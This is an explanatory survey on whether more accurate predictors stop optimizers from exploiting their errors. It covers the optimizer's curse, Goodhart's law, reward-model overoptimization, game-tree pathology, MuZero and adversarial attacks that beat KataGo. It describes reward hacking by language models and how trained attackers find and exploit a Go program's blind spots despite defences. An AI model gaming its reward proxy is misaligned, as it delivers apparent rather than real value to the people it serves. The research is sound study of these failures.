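# Do more accurate predictors stop optimizers from exploiting their errors, or does stronger search keep pace?

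## Picking the option a predictor rates highest

Many decisions involve listing the options, estimating how good each one would be, and taking the one with the highest estimate. Companies choose projects to fund this way, and many AI systems choose actions, molecules or sentences this way, using a learned model to score thousands or millions of options. Because the estimates contain errors, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Researchers disagree about whether this problem will fade as models improve, since better models make smaller errors but the search run against them also grows stronger.

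A *predictor* is a learned model that estimates how good an option is or what would follow from it. An *argmax choice* takes the option with the highest predicted value among all those examined. The *search budget* is how much searching the chooser can do. For example, suppose someone booking a holiday flat sorts two hundred listings by rating and takes the top one. The site's rating is a simple sort of predictor, taking the top listing is an argmax choice, and the two hundred listings are the search budget.

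Suppose a robot has to move a cup, and it has a *world model*, which predicts the next states of its surroundings given its own actions. Before the robot moves, its planning program generates a thousand sequences of motor commands, runs each through the world model, scores the predicted outcomes, and sends the best-scoring sequence to the motors. The search budget here is a thousand sequences. In other systems it is a number of iterations, or of gradient steps, which are small changes to an option in the direction that raises its score fastest. A predictor used in place of a costly measurement is called a *surrogate*, such as a learned model that a chemist uses to rank molecules instead of testing each in the laboratory.

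### Ten plans worth the same

Suppose the robot's planner has ten plans, each with a true value of 50 points. The predictor's error on each plan is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The predictor is unbiased, so its estimate for any plan picked in advance is 50 on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten Gaussian draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.7 points here. The predictor will therefore rate the chosen plan at about 57.7 points on average, though its true value is still 50.

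The multiplier of 1.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a study of how organisations choose between alternatives, which gave the effect its name. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) give a three-line proof of the effect that does not assume a bell curve. The top-rated option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the top-rated option's error averages zero or more.

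*Optimism* is the name for that excess, the predicted value of the chosen option minus the value it turns out to have. In the example it averages 7.7. *Regret* is the true value of the best available option minus that of the chosen one, and in the example it is exactly zero, because no plan was better than any other. (Usage varies. Smith and Winkler write of "expected disappointment" where the word here is optimism, and Ben-Haim calls the same quantity regret.)

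Optimism can be much larger than regret, even when both are positive. Suppose one plan is truly worth 52 and another 50, with the same errors as before. The planner picks the worse plan about 39% of the time. Its optimism averages 2.7 points and its regret 0.8. Optimism is greatest when the plans are equally good, as with the ten equal plans, and shrinks as their true values spread apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced faulty simulation figures in the original paper, but this pattern remained.

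Picking the highest-rated option exploits differences between the options' errors, so an error that all options share gives it nothing to exploit. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good alternatives, with each estimate equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time, because the chooser picks a high estimate whenever there is at least one. If the errors always move together, the chosen estimate is too high only 50% of the time, and the optimism averages zero.

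*Exploitation* means that the optimizer selects options because the predictor overrates them. This doesn't require cunning, since the planner in the example only sorts ten numbers. The same effect occurs in auctions, even though bidders want to avoid it. Each bidder estimates what the item is worth, the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated, and the winner overpays. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use it in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* to explain why picking a language model's best-scoring answer can backfire.

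### What more search does to true value

When all ten plans are equally good, more search cannot hurt, because every choice gives the same result. A different pool of plans can lead to other outcomes, even with the same ordinary errors.

In the second pool, the plans' true values follow a Gaussian with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. On average, 80% of an estimate's excess over 50 comes from the plan's true value rather than from prediction error, because the variance of the true values (100) is 80% of the variance of the estimates (125).

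The third pool is the same except that each plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a trap, a plan worth 20 that the predictor rates at 150. Each cell below gives the chosen plan's average predicted value, then its average true value.

| Plans examined | Equal plans | Varied plans | Varied plans with rare traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.7 / 50 | 67.2 / 63.8 | 68.0 / 63.3 |
| 100 | 62.5 / 50 | 78.0 / 72.4 | 84.9 / 67.4 |
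| 1,000 | 66.2 / 50 | 86.2 / 79.0 | 126.6 / 41.7 |

Predicted value and optimism rise in every column. True value stays level in the pool of equal plans, keeps rising in the pool of varied plans, and rises then falls when there are traps. *Overoptimization* is the range of search in which predicted value rises while true value falls. With traps, it starts at around 65 plans, where true value peaks at about 67.8. The decline has just begun at a hundred plans and is steep by a thousand.

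Much of the dispute confuses cases where stronger search raises true value with those where true value falls. In the pool of varied plans, search gains 15 points of true value while the gap between forecast and result grows from 3.4 points to 7.2. An observer who measures only the gap may conclude that the search is doing harm. It is as easy to overlook real harm, since at ten plans the traps lower the result by only half a point, which almost any test would miss.

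Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, formally define these outcomes. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is "weak" if true value stays below some ceiling short of its maximum however hard one selects, and "strong" if true value approaches its minimum. It is "benign" if true value approaches its maximum even though the correlation between predicted and true value among the selected options falls to zero. The pool of varied plans is a benign case. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when true values and errors are both Gaussian, and true values vary more than errors do, true value rises in proportion to the selection threshold (with a slope of 0.8 for the numbers above), while the predictor becomes almost useless for ranking the finalists. Testing the predictor only on top-scoring options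 would therefore make it look broken even while selection was still raising true value.

The outcome depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. Errors have *light tails* if their probability falls at least exponentially with size, as in a Gaussian, and *heavy tails* if it falls more slowly, as in a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the errors determines whether over-optimization is harmful or merely useless. The relationship between errors and true values also matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which errors are heavy-tailed and the largest tend to fall on the least valuable options, so harder selection drives true value towards zero.

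Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did much to popularize the word "overoptimization" with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of reward models, which predict how much people will like a language model's output. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models with human feedback, describes a recurring pattern in such training runs, in which the training score keeps climbing while separate evaluations peak and then decline. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the word more broadly for any optimization that has become "ineffective or harmful", which includes both a plateau and a collapse.

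In their abstract, Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall of true value an "inevitable" property of a broad class of selection methods, but their theorem is weaker. It shows that, under certain conditions, true value either moves in one direction as search increases or changes direction exactly once. True value can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Where it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. Because there is only one turning point, a developer with some access to true values can locate the peak and stop there.

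### Options unlike the training data

So far we have assumed that ordinary errors are equally large for every option. But real predictors learn from examples, and they are usually most accurate on options that resemble those examples. Search moves away from the examples. The robot's world model may have learned from thousands of ordinary reaches and grasps, but the sequence that scores highest among a million candidates may be a violent flick unlike anything in the training data. Statisticians call this *distribution shift*, because the options the predictor has to judge come from a different distribution than the ones it learned from. The predictor's accuracy on ordinary data may then be a poor guide to its error on the chosen option.

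Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting for noise from selecting options in regions where the predictor fits badly. In their machine learning example, a predictor fits a simple curve to a complicated relationship. The curve fits well in the observed region because the missing terms are small there, but choosing the highest predicted value then leads to regions where those terms are large. They also describe wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than the instruments can tolerate. They hold that selection for noise "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure, but they treat the badly fitted curve as a shortcoming of the particular model, which a better model could in principle repair.

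A predictor's average error can hide the problem even without any shift. The mean absolute error is about 4.0 points in the pool of varied plans and about 4.1 with the traps, so a developer comparing the two predictors on a random sample of plans would hardly tell them apart. Yet when choosing among a thousand plans, the planner with the traps ends up 37 points worse off.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) argues that predictive accuracy is necessary for efficient planning but not sufficient for safe planning, because a planner selects a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how it ranks against others. The paper counts a world model as exploitable if it ranks any policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. It is hard for a model to avoid being exploitable in this sense, because a single reversed pair is enough, however small the difference and however unlikely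 the planner is to choose either policy. An exploitable model can therefore do its user very little harm.

### Measuring how hard a system has searched

Comparing experiments requires a common scale for the amount of search. The simplest method to analyse is *best-of-N*, which draws N options at random from a starting distribution, such as a language model's answers to a question, and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. N is the search budget. Other methods have no N, such as reinforcement learning, which trains the system itself to produce high-scoring outputs. For these, researchers use the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the optimized distribution of outputs has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over the optimized system's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the optimized system and its probability under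 the original, and is measured in nats.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates KL divergence with a system that redraws until it gets an output from some chosen subset. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands in that subset. One nat corresponds to a subset that comes up in 37% of draws, and ten nats to one that comes up about once in 22,000.

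For best-of-N the usual formula is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Let u be an output's position when all possible outputs are ranked by predicted value, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For a random draw, u is uniform over that range, while for the best of N draws it has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) over best-of-N draws, which equals ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Ten draws give 1.4 nats and a thousand give 5.9, while 10 nats takes about 60,000. For large N, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many draws, which is why developers who want to optimize hard use other methods.

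The formula is an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the counterexample of a system with only two equally likely outputs, like a coin. Redrawing can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to exact when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the N draws, as with long passages of text. Two methods with the same KL divergence may also have done different amounts of search. OpenAI warns that "not all nats are equal", because for small amounts of optimization, best-of-N achieves more per nat than reinforcement learning does.

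### The two positions

On one view, the problem fades as predictors improve, because optimism comes from prediction error. In the ten-plan example, halving the standard deviation of the errors also halves the optimism, to under 4 points. More search raises it again only slowly, since in the table a hundredfold increase about doubles the optimism for equal plans. Developers can also train the predictor on the strange options that earlier searches found, so that the next search finds fewer surprises there. If traps become rarer faster than search budgets grow, each generation of predictors can withstand more search than the last, and true value keeps rising. OpenAI wrote that its reinforcement learning had typically reached around 10 nats before true performance began to fall, and that it hoped to go much further with improved reward models and training methods.

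On the other view, the problem persists because search improves too. More computing power allows both a better predictor and more search against it, and a more capable optimizer can reach options that a weaker one would never have tried. A lower average error does not guarantee that the worst errors shrink, and those are the errors a wide search finds. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this argument has taken place, states that an optimizer works on the whole proxy, including the parts its designers never wanted optimized. In the terms of the table, if the traps become a thousand times rarer and the planner examines a thousand times as many plans, it falls into them just as often.

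## Game programs: deeper search and imperfect evaluations since 1979

A chess program cannot play out every possible game, so it looks a few moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Looking further ahead means comparing many more estimates, any of which may be wrong. Programmers found that deeper search still made chess programs stronger. But in 1979 the computer scientist Dana Nau discovered a class of games in which deeper search leads to worse moves, an effect known as *game-tree pathology*.

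### How minimax passes errors up the tree

The standard way to look ahead is *minimax*. The program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the positions at that depth with an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates who is winning and so serves as the predictor. Then it works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions that can follow if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is to move, since the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the program. Finally, the program plays the move with the best score.

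Suppose a program must choose between move A, which wins against any reply, and move B, which loses if the opponent replies correctly. Its evaluation function labels every position "won" or "lost" and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. If the program looks only one move ahead, it labels the positions after A and B and chooses at random if the labels match. It picks A 90% of the time.

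Now the program looks one move further, with two possible replies to each move. Both positions that can follow A are truly won, but the program rates A as won only if it labels both correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The error rate for A therefore nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%.

Suppose only one of the two replies to B refutes it. The program wrongly rates B as won if it mislabels the refutation and labels the other position correctly, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. The chance of picking A is one minus the average of the error rates for A and B, or 86%, which is worse than with the shallower search. If both replies refute B, the error rate for B is only 1% and the chance of picking A is 90%, which is no better than with the shallower search.

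The damage grows with the number of replies. If each move has five replies, and one of the five replies to B refutes it, the deeper search picks A only 76% of the time, because it must label all five positions after A correctly. The optimizer's curse also applies to the opponent's replies, since the lowest of several scores tends to be too low.

Errors also build up from level to level. One example is a tree with two moves per position, in which won and lost positions occur at random and the player to move is winning 62% of the time at every level. Repeating the calculation for this tree gives a 90% chance of choosing correctly when searching one level deep, 87% at two levels, 86% at three and 82% at four.

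In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) studied an infinite family of game trees in which each position where the choice matters has m right moves and n wrong ones. Nau proved that as the search deepens without reaching the end of the game, the chance of a right choice approaches m/(m + n), the same as picking at random. The result holds for almost every distribution of evaluation errors and for all but finitely many values of m and n. Deeper search makes it increasingly likely that every move receives the same score, so the program has to guess. Don Beal independently found a related effect. In his 1980 model, as described on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology* page, scores passed up the tree by minimax were slightly less reliable than the evaluation function's own scores.

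### Why chess programs improved anyway

The proofs assume that the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated, but a chess move changes only a small part of the board. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) tested whether this matters by comparing two artificial games with identical rules. In both games, the board is a grid of squares, each marked as a win for one player or the other. The players take turns cutting the board into equal strips and keeping one, until a single square decides the game. The evaluation function is the share of the remaining squares that favour the player.

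In the first game, which Nau calls a P-game, the marks are random. In the second, an N-game, each possible cut adds or subtracts a point at random, and the mark on a square depends on the total along the path to it. Positions reached by nearly the same moves therefore have similar totals. Nau simulated 3,200 games of each kind, with seven moves per game and five choices per move. As the search depth rose from one to five, the share of right choices fell from 59.4% to 53.8% in P-games and rose from 96.9% to 99.8% in N-games. In both games the program always chose correctly once its search came within a move of the end.

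In the small tree above, deeper search did harm only when one reply refuted B and the other did not. These mixed cases are rarer when neighbouring positions resemble each other, because a bad move is then usually bad whatever the reply. The number of choices per move also matters. In P-games of the same length with only two choices per move, deeper search raised the share of right choices from 76.2% to 81.1%.

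Another possible explanation is that evaluations are more accurate at greater depth. In the small tree, when one reply refutes B, the deeper search breaks even only if the error rate falls from 10% at the first level to about 7% at the second. Nau reports a stricter requirement from Judea Pearl, who showed that for one class of games the error must fall by more than half with each extra level. Chess evaluations probably didn't improve that fast with depth, since Nau notes that they were notoriously inaccurate in the endgame.

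When a position is checkmate, however, the program knows its value and doesn't have to estimate it. Pearl found that the pathology disappears if some games end early, at random points throughout the tree, because a deeper search then finds more positions whose value is certain. If three in ten of the positions at the second level of the small tree were finished games, the average error there would drop to the 7% needed to break even. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) tested the idea by running one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels.

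Labelling positions only as wins or losses may also contribute to the pathology. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) models positions with graded values and finds that treating the evaluation error appropriately is enough to remove the pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises a 2010 study in which Nau and colleagues brought these explanations together. They concluded that the pathology is worst when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions have weakly related values, and the evaluation function can return only a few distinct scores. They found it in some sub-games of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

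Nau also tried changing how the search combines its scores. The program treated the scores as independent probabilities of winning and multiplied them, instead of taking the highest or lowest as minimax does. In P-games with two choices per move, its decisions improved with deeper search, while minimax's got worse. But when the two methods played each other, the new one won at most 55% of games, because slightly better choices at a few points in a game often don't lead to a win.

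### Search with a learned model

The strongest Go programs of the past decade learn their evaluation function from games they play against themselves, and combine scores by averaging. In *Monte Carlo tree search*, the program adds positions to its search tree one at a time. Each *simulation* follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well, moves that have rarely been tried, and moves that a neural network rates highly. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program averages that estimate into the score of every position along the path. After a set number of simulations, the program chooses a move based on how often the simulations visited each one. A single bad estimate therefore affects the choice less than it would under minimax.

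DeepMind's program AlphaZero searched this way using the exact rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, has to learn the rules as well. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a network that turns the current board into a list of numbers and updates the list for each imagined move. From these numbers, the network predicts the next move, the reward and the eventual outcome. It is trained only to get those predictions right up to five moves ahead, not to reconstruct the board.

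Comparing MuZero, which learns a model of the game, with AlphaZero, which is given the rules, directly tests whether search exploits a learned model's mistakes. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained both programs in Go with searches of 800 simulations, which took about 0.1 seconds per move, then let them search for up to 10 seconds per move. MuZero played as well as AlphaZero throughout, even when it searched a hundred times longer than in training. If the extra search had been finding errors in the learned rules, MuZero should have played worse than AlphaZero.

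Both programs relied on learned evaluations, so the comparison isolates the effect of errors in MuZero's model of the rules. In Go, at least, that model was accurate enough for every amount of search tested.

Extra search helped MuZero less on 57 Atari video games, where it had trained with 50 simulations per move. Average scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and dipped a little at much larger budgets. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go, but they didn't test this by running the same search with a perfect simulator.

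Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did run that comparison in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, puzzles and Go on a small board. Search was most useful during training, when it supplied better examples to learn from. A version that searched in training but not in the final test reached 90% of the full program's performance.

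They then gave trained programs more search than they had trained with, on every task except Go. The programs had trained with between 10 and 50 simulations per move. With 625, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below the baseline. When a perfect simulator replaced the learned model, extra search raised scores by only about 2 points at the median. The score on one game, Ms. Pac-Man, more than doubled, though the simulator also gave the program information that a player could not see.

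Hamrick and colleagues measured the effect of a better model more directly. They trained programs on a few mazes in a simplified Ms. Pac-Man, then tested them on new mazes using either the learned model or a perfect simulator. With the learned model, scores rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the perfect simulator, scores were somewhat higher and began to decline only at 3,125 simulations. Removing every error in the predicted movements therefore allowed roughly 25 times more search before scores fell. They attribute the remaining decline to errors in the learned evaluations and move suggestions.

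Those evaluations were least reliable for moves the program rarely made. The researchers replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one level before moving to the next, including actions the network rates as poor. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the simulator was perfect. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the program did much worse when it compared the estimated values of all its possible actions than when it took the action the network suggested. The program had seldom taken the unlikely actions in training, so its estimates of their value were more often badly wrong, and choosing the highest estimate selected for those errors. Ordinary MuZero is partly protected because its search mostly stays with moves the network rates highly.

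According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later MuZero-style programs have extended the method to games with chance events and more complicated sets of actions, and can learn from fewer games.

### Attacks on KataGo

Tests of playing strength usually pit a program against opponents that are trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained opponents to find the weaknesses of one program, KataGo. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a learned evaluation with Monte Carlo tree search.

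The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look inside it. They trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. While searching, the program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As it improved, the researchers made its opponent stronger by using later versions of KataGo and giving them more search. The first attack tricked KataGo into ending games too early, and a hand-written rule stopped this attack completely. The researchers then repeated the training against the protected version and found a second attack, which works because KataGo misjudges whether one kind of large group of stones is safe.

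More search helped KataGo, but the second attacker still won most of its games. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits* (simulations) per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The attacker won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each and could be off by more than ten points. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as many as 4,096, and takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

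The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo badly overrates its own position. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and it often detects the danger only one move before losing the group. This may explain why more search helps so little. Search corrects a mistake only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, and here the network makes the same mistake about a long series of related positions. Similarity between neighbouring positions protects chess programs from Nau's pathology, but it can also spread one error across a whole region of the tree.

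The weakness also exists in other networks. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions where the attack was already under way. Soon the original attacker could beat only KataGo's weakest settings. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended version, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

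In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo against trained attackers and tried new defences. In one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Each row below shows a version of KataGo against an attacker trained to beat it. The last column gives the computing power used to train the attacker as a share of that used to train the defender.

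| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| No defence, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Defended, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Defended, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Defended, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Defended, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Defended, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
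| Nine rounds of defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but none stopped attacks from succeeding. Between May 2023 and May 2024, the total computing power used to train KataGo rose by about 60%, and its training included more and more examples of the attack. Over the same period, the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 75%, with only slightly more computing power used to train the attacker. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the researchers also changed how they trained the attackers, but it does show that attackers could still beat KataGo after a year of further training on ordinary games and known attacks.

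How much extra search helps depends on the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found an unrelated attack that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but became much less effective as KataGo searched more. A new attack on the version with nine rounds of defence won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. They propose measuring a program's robustness by how quickly its win rate against an attacker rises as it searches more, compared with how quickly it rises against a copy of the program with a fixed search budget. None of the defended versions did well by that measure against the strongest attackers.

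Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's vulnerability came from its type of neural network, which detects local patterns and combines them. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players at high search budgets, but a new attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Training the attacker took nearly five times as much computing power as training the defender. The result is evidence against the network design being the cause, but it doesn't show that such a program can be attacked with little computing power.

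Defence might still succeed eventually. Training KataGo to resist one fixed attack took little computing power, and after the nine rounds KataGo lost only a few percent of games to attackers from earlier rounds. The difficulty was finding enough different attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take too much computing power to be practical, and Tseng and colleagues suggest finding faster ways to generate varied attacks.

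A program can therefore become stronger on average without becoming more reliable in the worst case. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. More training and search made KataGo stronger against opponents playing ordinary Go, but the attackers still induced blunders that an amateur could have avoided. A planner can run into its predictor's mistakes even without an opponent, as the Sokoban program did.

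## How the error at the chosen option grows with the number of options

How soon a search finds a predictor's worst errors, as the attacks on KataGo did, depends on how common those errors are. We can calculate the effect for simple kinds of error. If errors follow a bell curve, a modest gain in accuracy offsets an enormous increase in search. If they follow a power law, the error at the chosen option grows with search much faster than most predictors improve.

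### Shrinking the estimates

Besides describing the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler proposed a way to remove the optimism, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the chooser writes down a *prior*, a belief about how true values are spread. The chooser then moves each estimate towards the prior's mean, and moves it further if the estimate is noisy. When true values and errors are both Gaussian, the rule is

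corrected estimate = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = v²/(v² + s²).

Here m is the mean of the true values, v is their standard deviation, and s is the standard deviation of the errors. In the earlier pool of varied plans, m was 50, v was 10 and s was 5, so w was 0.8. The plan with the highest estimate out of a thousand had an average estimate of 86.2. The rule adjusts this to 79.0, which matches the plan's average true value.

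The corrected estimate is the average true value of all the options that share a given raw estimate. Choosing an option by its raw estimate doesn't change that average, so the corrected estimate is still right on average for the chosen option.

If every estimate is equally noisy, the rule leaves the ranking unchanged, so it improves the forecast but not the choice. If some estimates are noisier than others, it can change the choice too. Suppose plan A has an estimate of 80 and an error standard deviation of 5, and plan B has an estimate of 85 and an error standard deviation of 20. The corrected estimates are 74 for A and 57 for B, so the chooser should take A.

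Commenters on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argued about whether optimism matters if it doesn't change which option is chosen. One described a system that can only tell which of two options is better and never forecasts how good either will be. Its results can't fall short of a forecast, yet it makes the same choices as a forecasting system. The argument holds when all errors come from the same bell curve, but it doesn't show that the ranking is sound. Plan B and the rare traps in the earlier example do harm by making the ranking wrong.

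The post's author replied that correction requires knowing the distributions, which people rarely do. Underestimating the noise can leave even the corrected forecast much too high. If the errors in the varied pool had a standard deviation of 10 but the chooser assumed 5, the corrected forecast for the best of a thousand plans would be 86.7 and the actual result would be 72.9. Some versions of the method are less sensitive to such mistakes. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested one at Meta and report less bias than existing methods even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

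### Bell-curve errors

Suppose N equally good options have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation s. The probability that an error exceeds x standard deviations is roughly e^(−x²/2). The largest of N errors should lie near the point that one draw in N exceeds, where e^(−x²/2) = 1/N. Solving for x gives

optimism ≈ s × √(2 ln N).

The approximation is slightly too high. For a million options it gives 5.3 standard deviations, while the true average is 4.9. But it still shows how slowly optimism grows. Going from a million options to a trillion raises optimism by about 40%, and cutting s by about 30% cancels the increase.

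If true values and errors are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and s, the highest of N estimates averages √(1 + s²) times the expected maximum of N standard Gaussian draws. On average, 1/(1 + s²) of that estimate is true value and the rest is error.

| Standard deviation of errors | Options | True value of choice | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a million | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 | a trillion | 5.0 | 5.0 |
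| 0.5 | a million | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | a trillion | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Here, more search and a better predictor both always raise the true value of the chosen option. Halving the errors cuts optimism by more than two-thirds, because an option's ranking then depends more on its true value. Even with a million times more search, the better predictor has less than half the optimism that the worse one started with. If all prediction errors were like this, those who expect better predictors to outpace stronger search would be right.

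### Power-law errors

Suppose instead that the probability of an error above x is (s/x)³, for any x larger than s. The largest of N errors is then around s × N^(1/3), the value of x at which this probability equals 1/N. Going from a million options to a trillion multiplies the largest error by 100, so the developer has to cut s by 99%, rather than 30%, to keep that error the same.

Let true values again be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and let s be 0.01. This predictor is very accurate by ordinary measures. Its estimates have a correlation of 0.99996 with the true values, and only one option in a million has an error above 1. But the largest error grows as the cube root of N, while the largest true value grows only as √(2 ln N), so the largest error overtakes the largest true value at about 240 million options.

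With s at 0.001, the crossover comes at about 390 billion options. A tenfold better predictor therefore allows about 1,600 times more search before it fails in the same way. A factor of 1,000 comes from the cube in the error law. The remaining factor of about 1.6 arises because a larger pool contains better options, which an option with a large error has to outscore.

The chosen option's true value starts to fall well before the crossover, because even a small chance of picking a worthless option outweighs the gain from further search. For s = 0.01 it peaks at about 5, after roughly five million options, and for s = 0.001 it peaks after roughly six billion. At ten billion options, the option chosen using the s = 0.01 predictor is worth less than 0.2 on average, compared with 0 for a random pick.

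The Bayesian correction still works if the chooser knows the error distribution, but it no longer shrinks every estimate moderately. When s is 0.01, an option with an estimate of 5 is almost certainly worth about 5. An option with an estimate of 7 is worth only about 0.7 on average, because true values of 7 are so rare that a large error is over a hundred times more likely to explain the estimate. A chooser who knows this would take the option estimated at 5 over the one estimated at 7. A chooser who assumed Gaussian errors with the same standard deviation would forecast a value of almost exactly 7 for the second option.

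Some heavy tails are much thinner than a power law. Suppose the probability of an error above x is e^(−√(x/s)), which falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law. The largest error then grows as s × (ln N)². The table gives the number of options at which the largest error overtakes the largest true value.

| Probability of an error above x | Crossover for s = 0.01 | Crossover for s = 0.001 |
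|---|---|---|
| (s/x)³ | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹¹ |
| e^(−√(x/s)) | 6 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁵⁴ |
| Gaussian with standard deviation s | never | never |

In the middle row, search still wins eventually, but after one tenfold improvement no physical computer could examine enough options to reach that point. So even if errors are heavy-tailed, the answer depends on how heavy the tail is and whether real search budgets come anywhere near the crossover.

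Developers may be able to change the tail's shape as well as its scale. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that averaging several independent measures reduces the typical error but leaves the tail as heavy as that of the worst measure. They add that robust statistics offers better ways to combine measures. Under the cubic law, averaging three predictors makes large errors only nine times rarer. The median of the three has a large error only if at least two of them do, and the probability of that is about 3 × (s/x)⁶. For s = 0.01, using the median moves the crossover from 240 million options to more than 10¹⁷. This gain depends on the predictors having independent errors, but predictors that learned from similar data may overrate the same options.

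### What the theorems require

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) gives an intuition for why the shape of the tail matters so much. A Gaussian draw that is at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above. If errors and true values are both Gaussian, extremes of either are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from some of each. Under the cubic law, an error above 4 has a 51% chance of being above 5, so once part of a high score comes from error, an even higher score is most likely to come from more error.

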